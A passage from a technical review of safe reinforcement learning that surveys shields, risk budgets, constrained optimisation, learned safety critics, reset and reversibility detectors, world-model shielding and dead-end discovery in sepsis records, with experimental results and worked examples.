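| 20% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% | 9.7%, 90.8% |

The δ-shield never intervened, so the agent's risk was the same as with no shield. On other tasks it sometimes blocked nearly as much as the zero-tolerance shield. The pessimistic shield was also too strict to be very useful, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the δ-shield. The constructed shields kept to the limit and usually permitted more than the other safe shields. In the corridor with a 10% limit, for example, the offline shield permitted about 20% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, compared with 2% under zero tolerance. The constructed shields needed more memory, but never more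 than 500 megabytes, and could check at least 700 choices per second. Most nearly reached their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded choices.

A detector that ends episodes early may need information about earlier steps as well as the current state. An agent can reach the same position with most of its risk allowance left in one episode and none in another. Its safe action set can be empty in only the second episode, so a detector that receives only the position cannot distinguish the two episodes.

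### Carrying a risk budget

One solution is to include the remaining risk allowance in the state. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this with a budget for expected future cost. The cost can represent the probability of harm or some smaller damage. The agent chooses a probability for each action and assigns each action a share of the budget. The shield checks that each share is at least the lowest expected cost achievable after that action, and that the average of the shares does not exceed the current budget. If the average is too high, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average within the budget. If even that action appears to exceed the budget, the shield selects it anyway.

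Randomizing between actions can earn rewards that a stricter shield would rule out. In one example, the best policy takes a costly action half the time, and its expected cost equals the limit of 0.5. A classical shield would block this action because it is costly. A method that applied the limit to each episode separately would also block it, because any episode that included the action would exceed the limit.

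ProSh doesn't need a model of the environment because it learns to estimate the lowest achievable cost from experience, but relying on these estimates weakens its guarantee. If the estimates are wrong by at most Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the excess could be 10, as large as the cost limit in four of the six tasks used to test ProSh. These tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs, and each method ran with three random seeds.

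ProSh kept its cost below the limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after the first few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On two tasks that involved steering around hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. On those hazard tasks, it was much safer than most alternatives but earned less reward than some. The proof that its restrictions need not exclude the best policy covers only environments with predictable outcomes.

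### When the probabilities are uncertain

A risk estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a designer estimates from 100 trials that brakes slip 1% of the time, the true rate could easily be 3%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimated probability with a range that very probably contains the true value. Their shield assumes the worst combination of values within these ranges. It also keeps a risk budget, which the agent must divide in advance among the possible next states so that the worst-case average of the shares does not exceed the current budget.

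They prove that every policy this shield permits meets the limit, provided the ranges are correct. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the shield permits a policy about as rewarding as any safe one. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the agent gives the shield extra information. In the two-room example, the robot would have to divide its 50% budget between the rooms before the coin flip. It could assign 100% to one room and 0% to the other, which would determine what the shield permits in each.

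The experiments used a media streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often exceeded the limit when there were few samples, while the robust shields stayed within it. With more samples, the robust shields became less restrictive, and their agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. But in a slippery version of Pacman, there was no valid robust shield at the smallest sample sizes, because the ranges were so wide that even the safest policy might exceed the limit. The proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the tests, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% risk of harm per episode would complete all 15 without harm 46% of the time.

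These shields need their samples before training starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield as the agent learns. The method is given the possible outcomes but has to estimate how likely they are. Suppose the data suggest that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield would block the action, while an optimistic one would permit it, which would let the agent gather more data. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits every action whose estimated risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

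A robust shield can block an action simply because the agent has rarely tried it, so the agent never gets the data that would show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, but this weakens safety during training. Robust shields also did not always produce safer final policies. In a simulated aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield later kept it on that route because other routes were less familiar and so looked riskier.

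The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead to count the risk. Brorholt and colleagues tested this with a crossroads where the agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers more reward but can lead to harm. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes under its final policy ended in harm, the same as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes ended in harm. In another task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Extending the look-ahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

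### Limits on average cost

Some kinds of damage are acceptable in small amounts. A delivery robot might be allowed to spend a few seconds too close to pedestrians, for example, but not several minutes. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can set a limit on such damage. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ D

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and D is the limit.

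The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which combines both quantities in a single expression. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − D)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. λ has to adapt because a fixed penalty cannot in general enforce a non-zero limit.

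The policy can exceed the limit while the price is still adjusting, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The updates may also overshoot and swing back and forth around the limit, according to *CSPO* (2026). An alternative called constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the cost at every update. If Δθ is the change to the policy's parameters, the textbook gives a simplified version of each update as

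maximise g_R · Δθ subject to J_C(old policy) + g_C · Δθ ≤ D and ½ Δθ · HΔθ ≤ ε

Here g_R and g_C estimate how fast the reward and the cost change with the parameters. The last condition, in which H measures how much the policy's behaviour changes, keeps the update small enough for these estimates to be reasonably accurate. CPO then checks the update and shrinks it if necessary. CPO still relies on estimates, so it can exceed the limit too.

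*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm designed to keep the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The algorithm draws several plausible models of the system from the data collected so far and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. Its safety guarantee depends on starting with a safe policy and on assumptions about how far the real system can differ from the initial model.

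A policy that meets the cost limit on average can still far exceed it in individual episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The Lagrangian method would not correct this, because the multiplier responds only to the average.

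Tetteh and Fleming measured how often this happens in practice by running trained policies for 100 episodes each. In one task, a simulated robot steered towards goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode:

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
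| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the cost limit on average, and it achieved little of the task. In its worst episodes, the cost was still more than five times the limit. Across three such navigation tasks, the cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints in navigation tasks, the agents' returns fell towards zero before their worst episodes came within the limit. In two running tasks, though, training with a limit below the real one was enough to bring the worst episodes within the real limit, and the agents kept their returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, while in the navigation tasks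 safe episodes were either rare or earned little.

### Ending an episode when the budget cannot last

If the cost limit must hold in every episode, the agent needs to know how much of its budget remains. An agent with plenty left may take a high-cost shortcut that would be a mistake for one with almost none. *Saute RL* (2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state, so the same policy can also work with different limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that the agent needs no other information about its past costs to choose well.

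The remaining budget makes it possible to define a safe action set for costs. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, write Q*(s, a) for the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, including the cost of a itself. If b is the remaining budget, then

safe action set = {a : Q*(s, a) ≤ b}

The safe action set is empty when every course of action costs more than b. Without discounting, this means the episode should end when the cost so far plus the lowest achievable future cost exceeds the limit.

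Suppose a drone may spend at most 10 minutes of a flight above houses. It has spent 8, which leaves a budget of 2, but the shortest way out takes another 3. No safe action is left, so the episode can end now, before the drone passes its limit. An early-terminated decision process, which stops an episode only once its cost (here, the time above houses) has passed the limit, would let the drone fly on for those 3 minutes. If the drone had spent only 7 minutes above houses, its one safe action would be to take the shortest way out.

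The rule for harm states is the special case where harm costs 1, everything else costs 0 and the budget is 0. The episode then ends exactly when harm becomes unavoidable. Conversely, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) turns a cost limit into a zero-violation problem by treating a negative remaining budget as the harm. The backward recursion for harm states then applies unchanged, but to more states. With whole-number costs and a budget of 10, each original state becomes 11, one for each possible remaining budget from 0 to 10. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that McMahan and Zhu proved hardness results for limits that must hold at every step, so an efficient exact solution may not exist for every problem.

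If future costs are discounted, the remaining budget must be rescaled after each step. After a step that costs c, the basic version of Brahmanage and Kumar's method updates the budget b to (b − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. It divides by γ because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them.

Random costs create another problem, because Q* is then an average. Suppose the drone has 2 minutes of budget left and can take a route whose cost is equally likely to be 0 or 4 minutes, depending on the wind. The expected cost is 2 minutes, so the rule permits the route. If the wind is bad, the drone can't avoid a cost of 4 minutes with only 2 left in its budget, so its safe action set becomes empty.

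Whether the episode should end at that point depends on whether the limit applies to every flight or to the average over many flights. If it applies to every flight, the drone has failed, and the route should not have been permitted. The designer should have used the worst possible cost instead of the average, at the risk of leaving very few permitted actions. If the limit applies only to the average, the route was acceptable, because flights below the limit offset those above it. Ending the flights that exceed the limit as failures would teach the drone to avoid a route that the limit allows.

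Brahmanage and Kumar find that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces the limit only when outcomes are predictable, so they track a different quantity when outcomes are random. ProSh handles the same problem by adjusting the budget after each random outcome. In the drone's case, it would raise the budget to 4 after bad wind and lower it to 0 after good wind, which keeps the average at 2. The drone could then continue after bad wind, with just enough budget for the unavoidable cost.

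Experiments that include the budget in the agent's state have had mixed results. In the ProSh comparison, a version of Sauté RL kept its average cost within the limit on all six tasks and earned the highest reward on one, but it earned almost no reward on the two tasks with hazards to avoid. Tetteh and Fleming tested four variants on their own hazard task and looked at the worst episodes instead of the average. None of the variants brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit, and stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero. These variants penalized the agent only after it had overspent its budget, so the experiment did not test ending an episode as soon as overspending becomes unavoidable.

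## Learning to detect unavoidable harm during training

A designer who has no exact model can instead train a detector on the agent's experience. Most learned detectors adapt reinforcement learning's value estimates to predict harm instead of reward. They differ in the data they need and in how well they distinguish states where harm is unavoidable from states where the agent has not yet learned to avoid it.

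### Safety critics

A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates the chance of harm after an action. It learns from single steps. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the training program moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if s′ is a harm state and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the agent's next action. A collision raises the estimate for the step before it, and repeated updates carry the warning further back. If the discount factor γ is 1 and the episode ends when harm occurs, Q is the probability of harm.

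The estimate depends on which policy chooses a′. Suppose the braking car has reliable brakes but a poor driver, who brakes 90% of the time and otherwise holds the speed. From (7, 4), the car must brake four times in a row to avoid a crash. After the first, the driver must brake three more times, so a critic trained on this driver gives braking at (7, 4) a crash risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, although a driver who always braked would face no risk. With a threshold of 10%, the critic would wrongly flag (7, 4) as a state with no safe action.

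A critic for the safest policy avoids this mistake. Its update uses the lowest estimate available in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there:

c + (1 − c) γ × (lowest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

This critic assigns a risk of 0 to braking at (7, 4) and a high risk to every action at (6, 4). A state's safe action set is empty when the estimated risk of every action in that state is above the threshold.

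The choice matters more for ending episodes early than for a shield. If training ended every episode at (7, 4), the poor driver would never practise braking from there, so the critic would get no new data to correct its estimate.

### Recovery RL and the safest policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a safety critic to divide control between two policies. A task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy tries to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. The method works as follows:

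1. Collect examples of harm under supervision, and train the critic and the recovery policy on them before the task begins.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
3. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
4. Update the critic and both policies with the result. For the task policy, record the action it proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced it.

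The last rule lets the task policy learn what happens when it proposes something dangerous. Without it, the agent rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, such as pulling a block out from among others without toppling them. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to steer its tip around obstacles using camera images, the ratio was 3 times as high. The critic needed few examples. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, although the main experiments used 20,000. Results were much worse with no examples.

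In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger before the harm. Either no safe action was left by then, or the recovery policy failed to find one.

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the two policies acting together, so its estimate includes mistakes the task policy is likely to make. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that this makes the agent too cautious. They compare it to a beginner who drives off a few narrow roads, decides narrow roads are dangerous and stops practising on them. With an expert ready to take over, the beginner could keep practising. They somewhat exaggerate the problem by describing the critic as one for the task policy alone, but the combined policy still includes the inexperienced task policy.

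Their own critic evaluates only the recovery policy, which they train to be as safe as possible. The critic therefore detects dead ends, which other researchers have looked for in hospital data. They prove that a perfect critic of the recovery policy permits every policy that a critic of the task policy would permit, and possibly more.

Such a critic is harder to train from recorded data. The update uses the action with the lowest estimated risk, and an action that never appears in the data may have a low estimate by accident. Zhang and colleagues used a technique that estimates the value of the best recorded actions without using estimates for unrecorded ones. They started with two million recorded steps, half from an ordinary agent's training and half from random actions, which they included because the ordinary agent's failures were too alike. They kept only the 100 steps before each violation.

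They tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode:

| Task | Violations in training, no safety method | Recovery RL: violations, final return | Zhang and colleagues: violations, final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, static | 1,642 | 311, 2.8 | 119, 2.9 |
| Simple, dynamic | 3,330 | 92, 7.5 | 86, 20.8 |
| Point robot | 12,375 | 408, 1.2 | 236, 14.1 |
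| Car robot | 14,850 | 1,006, 1.8 | 786, 15.4 |
| Four-legged robot | 31,450 | 546, 7.0 | 706, 7.0 |

The new critic led to fewer violations in four of the five tasks, and the agent learned the point and car tasks, which Recovery RL's agent barely learned. But the final policies were not always safer. In the car task, 9.1% of test episodes ended in a violation, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

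Part of the improvement came from the training technique. When Zhang and colleagues gave Recovery RL a similar multi-step update without their protection against unrecorded actions, it became less cautious but still intervened far too often. They also attached each trained critic and recovery policy to an agent trained separately on the point robot task. Recovery RL's pair overrode 55% of the agent's actions. Theirs overrode 28%, and the agent earned a higher return with no violations in 500 episodes.

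### Keeping the boundary clear

Zhang and colleagues also show when a safest-policy critic clearly separates states where harm is avoidable from states where it isn't. If outcomes are predictable and, as Thomas and colleagues assume, harm follows within T steps once it is unavoidable, the critic's lowest estimate is 0 in the first group and at least γ^(T−1) in the second. For the braking car with speeds up to 5, T is 4. With γ = 0.9, the lowest estimate is 0 where harm is avoidable and at least 0.73 where it isn't, so almost any threshold between those values works.

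If harm could take 100 steps to occur, the second figure would fall to about 0.00003, which a neural network could not reliably distinguish from 0. Random outcomes also make the boundary less clear, because they produce states with every level of risk in between.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, avoid the need for a known T by changing the rewards. Their safety agent earns up to 1 for each safe step and, if harm occurs at step t of the episode, receives a penalty of

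1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

The penalty grows with time as fast as discounting shrinks it, so it always outweighs the rewards collected on the way to the harm. If the value function is learned perfectly, the value is positive when harm is avoidable and negative when it isn't.

The learned values were not accurate enough for a threshold of zero. In a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a threshold of 67 kept every test episode free of harm, but the return was 7.1. An unfiltered agent had a return of 46.4 and avoided harm in fewer than 2% of episodes. Sue and colleagues also tried the filter on a real soft robotic limb, which had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They had trained the filter in a simulator whose predictions were off by about 15 degrees, and they had to raise the threshold to 90. The limb stayed within its limit, but the filter was very conservative. A training program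 that ended episodes at the same threshold would produce many false alarms.

Another solution is to stop discounting harm. In *RECREG*, a successor to Recovery RL, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy with a cost of 1 for any harm, however late it occurs. They prove that the policy with the lowest expected cost identifies exactly the states whose lowest achievable risk is below a chosen limit. To keep small risks from accumulating unnoticed, their shield gives each step a risk allowance, and the allowances for the whole episode add up to no more than the limit.

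The shield can use known probabilities, a model estimated from data, or a critic alone. The guarantee holds from the start of training if the probabilities are known, but a shield that uses only a critic becomes reliable only as the estimates converge. The proofs cover systems small enough to list their states in a table, and a version for larger problems depends on a well-calibrated learned model.

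### Learning the worst violation

These critics record only whether harm occurs. A learned reachability value also uses how close the system is to harm, which designers can often measure. Yu and colleagues use the Hamilton–Jacobi value with its sign reversed, so that a positive value means danger. The agent learns this value from observed steps, without a grid or a model. A function h(s) replaces the margin; it measures the violation and is positive only in harm states.

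The reachability value stores the worst violation along a path, which avoids the averaging that Yu and colleagues object to in cost limits. It also makes safe steps more informative, because it distinguishes between the car missing the wall by a centimetre and missing it by ten metres. A critic with costs of 0 and 1 receives the same signal in both cases.

Training still needs discounting, because the recursion may not converge without it. Yu and colleagues use a discounted version, which for the safest policy is

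V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), min over actions of V(s′) )

The first term includes the current distance from harm, which can make the detector miss a danger that is still a few steps away. For the braking car, let h be 1 in a collision and minus the distance otherwise. At (6, 4), where a crash is certain, the value is 0.87 with γ = 0.99, so the detector flags the state. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.22, so the detector misses it.

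Yu and colleagues' algorithm learns the value for the agent's current policy, so early in training this value can overstate danger, as other current-policy critics can. A single policy handles both reward and safety, and each state has its own penalty weight. In a state with no safe action, the weight rises to a large cap, so the agent ignores reward there and tries only to reduce the violation.

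They checked the result on a simple system in which the agent controls the acceleration of an object on a line. The learned set closely matched the true viability kernel, which a numerical solver can find for this system. In a simulated quadrotor task, the trained agent followed its path accurately without violations, while a method based on a barrier function stayed safe only by flying horizontally. However, the agent committed more violations early in training because it explored right up to the boundary.

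### Learning to return to the start

On a real robot, someone may have to put everything back in place after each episode. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, turned this chore into a way to detect trouble. Their agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for returning to the start. The reset policy earns reward for being near a starting state, so its value is low wherever it does not expect to get back. The algorithm alternates between them:

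1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If the reset policy's value for that action is below a minimum, the program aborts the attempt before carrying out the action.
3. After an abort, or when time runs out, the reset policy tries to return to the start.
4. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment.

The value estimates come from a group of networks, 20 in most experiments, because a single network can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. When Eysenbach and colleagues used only one, the agent failed to learn a task in which an arm pushes a puck.

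With the full group, the agent learned that task with half as many manual resets as ordinary training. A simulated robot running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, partly because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. Raising the minimum value made the agent more cautious. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

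In this method, the program aborts when the proposed action looks irreversible, even if another action would have been safe. To find states with no safe action, it would have to check that every action has a low reset value.

Even then, the test would require a way back to the start, as Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety does, so it would also flag places where the robot could stay unharmed. An abort is therefore a good reason to switch policies, but it should not usually lead to a terminal penalty unless being stuck is itself the harm.

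### Asking a person

People can often recognise a hopeless state more easily than they can define one. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, used human labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a state is reversible, meaning that the agent can still get back to where it started. Their method, PAINT, works as follows:

1. The agent practises until the classifier's estimate that the state is reversible falls below 0.5.
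2. The agent requests help, and may first take some random actions to collect more examples.
3. A person labels a few of the states visited since the last reset, and then resets the environment.
4. The program retrains the classifier on all the labels so far.

The method also gives irreversible states a very low value, a penalty adapted from the method of Thomas and colleagues.

Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state with few labels. The person first labels the middle state of the attempt. If it is reversible, the search continues in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half. An attempt of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels.

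States from which harm is certain have the same property, so a designer could label them in the same way. The search doesn't work for a detector with a probability threshold, because a car can pass through a state with a 30% risk of harm and come out safely.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. In a maze with trenches, the agent visited 200,000 states and needed 3,260 labels. PAINT used 1,021 labels and 80 resets on a task in which a robot moved a mug around a table, and 2,083 labels and 124 resets on a peg insertion task. On these two tasks, it needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods, including Leave No Trace. For a running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT used 8,748 labels, compared with 3 million for a method that needs a label at every step.

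The classifier produced both false alarms and misses. In the maze, it flagged every area away from the route to the goal, including places the agent could easily have left. These false alarms helped the agent because it had no reason to visit those areas, but they would be a problem if the goal moved. When irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones, and the agent then stays stuck for a long time without requesting help.

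### Imagining the future

Another way to predict harm is to simulate what will happen next. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this for Atari games with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game will respond to each action. Before the agent acts, the world model simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps each, with the task policy choosing the actions. A safety critic estimates the harm beyond the last step, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. If at least 99% of the continuations look free of harm, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid harm takes over.

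The look-ahead must be long enough to reach the harm, as in the crossroads task of Brorholt and colleagues, but looking further ahead lets prediction errors build up. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated probability can be accurate to within ε over n steps if the model's error at each step is at most ε/n. With their settings of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the predicted probabilities for the next state could be off by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Such accuracy would be very hard to confirm for a model trained on images.

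The shield reduced violations in all five games compared with the same agent without it. Violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in one game but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in another. In the second of these games, two simpler agents with no safety method had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each result comes from a single run. The guarantees are weak early in training, when the world model and the backup policy have learned little.

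The imagined continuations show what the current task policy would do, so a warning may mean only that this policy is bad. A program could more accurately identify states with no safe action by also simulating the backup policy and ending the episode only if both policies fail.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the look-ahead without requiring a complete model of the environment. A critic estimates the chance that an option, a planned course of action lasting many steps, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agent performed the task equally well.

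Several recent methods learn a reachability value inside a world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to harms that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. It replaces the function h with a classifier trained on labelled images. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new harm while the robot is running by supplying an image of that harm.

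A world model can make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with failures absent from that data. Disagreement among several models is a common warning sign, but *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that the models can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed despite the existing filters.

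Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. If recent errors have been large, the filter considers a range of states around the prediction and uses the worst value among them. In the slippery zone, this made the car turn away in time.

### The need to see harm first

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. A new critic therefore has no information about where the harm is. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, trained a shield during learning with no prior knowledge of the environment. The shield cut violations by about half, but many remained.

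Designers can produce some examples of harm under controlled conditions. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They could use the same examples for any task in that environment, because the data only had to show how things go wrong. A simulator can also provide examples of harm, though the soft limb experiment shows that an inaccurate simulator may require a lot of caution.

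Another option is to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous, but this can stop the agent from exploring. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid world, agents that aborted whenever any network in the group gave a low value failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. Agents explored efficiently when they aborted only if every network gave a low value.

In a simulator, the only loss from harm is computing time, so the designer can let the first episodes run until harm occurs, train the detector on them, and then start ending episodes early. After that, the detector gets few new examples of harm, and nobody finds out whether harm was really unavoidable in a flagged state. Letting a small random share of flagged episodes continue would provide that evidence. Brorholt and colleagues similarly let their agent ignore the shield on some exploratory steps.

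### Choosing a detector

The best choice depends mainly on what the designer already has:

| Available | Suitable detector | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator | Safest-policy critic, or a reachability value if distance from harm is measurable | Differences between the simulator and the real system |
| A robot that can usually return to its starting point | Reset policy, as in Leave No Trace | Flags safe states from which the robot can't return |
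| A person who can label states | Reversibility classifier, as in PAINT | Misses kinds of trouble that appear late in training |
| A trusted backup policy | Critic for that policy | Flags states that a better policy could escape |
| Recorded images with labelled failures | Reachability value in a world model | Wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations |

A simulator that can save and restore states also lets the designer restart from a flagged state many times with different policies. If any of them avoids harm, the flag was a false alarm, at least when outcomes are predictable. If all of them fail, the state may still have a safe action that none of them found.

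A trusted backup policy makes the detector much easier to train, because the critic only has to evaluate that policy rather than search for the safest one. Full braking is the safest policy for the braking car, so a critic trained on it would find exactly the states with no safe action. But if the car could also swerve, the same critic would raise false alarms wherever steering could still prevent the crash.

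## Learning to detect unavoidable harm from past records

A detector can learn from thousands of simulated car crashes. Hospitals can't experiment on patients in this way, but they have records of many who recovered or died. Learning from a fixed set of records is called offline reinforcement learning. In medicine, researchers have mostly used it to look for the best treatment, which is difficult because the records contain only the treatments that doctors chose. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* describes the more modest aim of finding treatments to avoid.

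Dead-end discovery is a method for finding states from which harm is certain whatever the agent does. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the theory to help agents explore environments with many dead ends and only distant rewards. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

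### From outcomes to probabilities

The program assigns a reward of −1 to the step on which a patient dies and 0 to every other step. It doesn't discount rewards, so a death counts the same however late it comes. The return is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who recovers, so a treatment plan's value, which is its average return, is minus the probability of death. A plan with a 30% chance of death has a value of −0.3.

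The plan with the highest value is the one with the lowest chance of death. If Q*(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a in state s and the best possible treatments afterwards, then

−Q*(s, a) = lowest achievable chance of death after treatment a

Apart from the minus sign, this is the risk of an action that Pranger and Könighofer calculate from a known model. Here a neural network has to estimate it from records. Fatemi and colleagues divide it into three parts:

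−Q*(s, a) = P(s, a) + F(s, a) + M(s, a)

P is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, and F is the chance that the patient dies at this step. M is the chance that the patient dies later even though the next state is not a dead end and all later care is the best possible.

A state is a dead end exactly when every treatment has a value of −1. If a treatment left any chance of recovery, immediately or later, its average return would be above −1. A value of −1 therefore requires every possible next state to be either death or another state where every treatment has a value of −1. The same is true of each later state until the patient dies. The returns must be undiscounted, because discounting would make a certain but distant death look like a small risk.

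### The security rule

The security rule limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If the chance of immediate death or a dead end is at least λ, the policy may choose that treatment with a probability of at most 1 − λ. P and F are usually unknown, but Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy π obeys the rule if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a)

Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a dead end and a 10% chance of killing the patient at once. In the other 30% of cases, the patient reaches a state where the best care still fails one time in three, which adds another 10%. The total risk is 80%, so the value is −0.8 and the cap on the probability of choosing the treatment is 20%. The rule would have allowed 30%, because it doesn't count the last 10% of risk. Even if doctors gave this treatment to half of such patients, a policy that obeyed the cap would give it to at most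 20%.

The cap lowers the risk but does not limit it to a chosen level. A policy could still give the dangerous treatment to one patient in five when a nearly harmless one was available. The probabilities of the treatments must add up to 100%, so no policy can obey the rule in a dead end, where every cap is 0. The rule can also be impossible to obey where harm is avoidable. If there are only two treatments and each has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, the caps add up to 40%. With 25 treatments, as in the sepsis study, the caps add up to less than 100% only when the average risk is above 96%.

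The rule still holds if the estimates are too pessimistic, as long as the values in dead ends are correct. A network could therefore learn the value of the doctors' policy instead of the best one, and the caps would just be tighter than necessary. But in a detector, the same pessimism would cause false alarms.

### Two networks and two thresholds

Learned values are rarely exactly −1, so a detector needs a threshold. Fatemi and colleagues also train a second network on good outcomes, with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Its value is the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every episode ended in death or recovery and both networks were perfect, the second would be redundant, since the chances of death and recovery would add up to 1. In practice the networks make different mistakes, so the program raises a flag only when both values are below their thresholds. Lowering the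 thresholds gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

The method's first test was LifeGate, a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a "life gate". The agent observes only its own coordinates and can move in four directions or stay put. In ordinary cells, it has a 40% chance of drifting one cell to the right whatever it chooses. In dead-end cells, its choices have no effect. At each step it has a 70% chance of moving right and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a "death gate".

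An agent five cells from the death gate takes about seven steps on average to reach it, but could take any number. The time to harm therefore has no maximum, although Thomas and colleagues assume it does. Because the method does not discount, the correct value of these cells is still −1.

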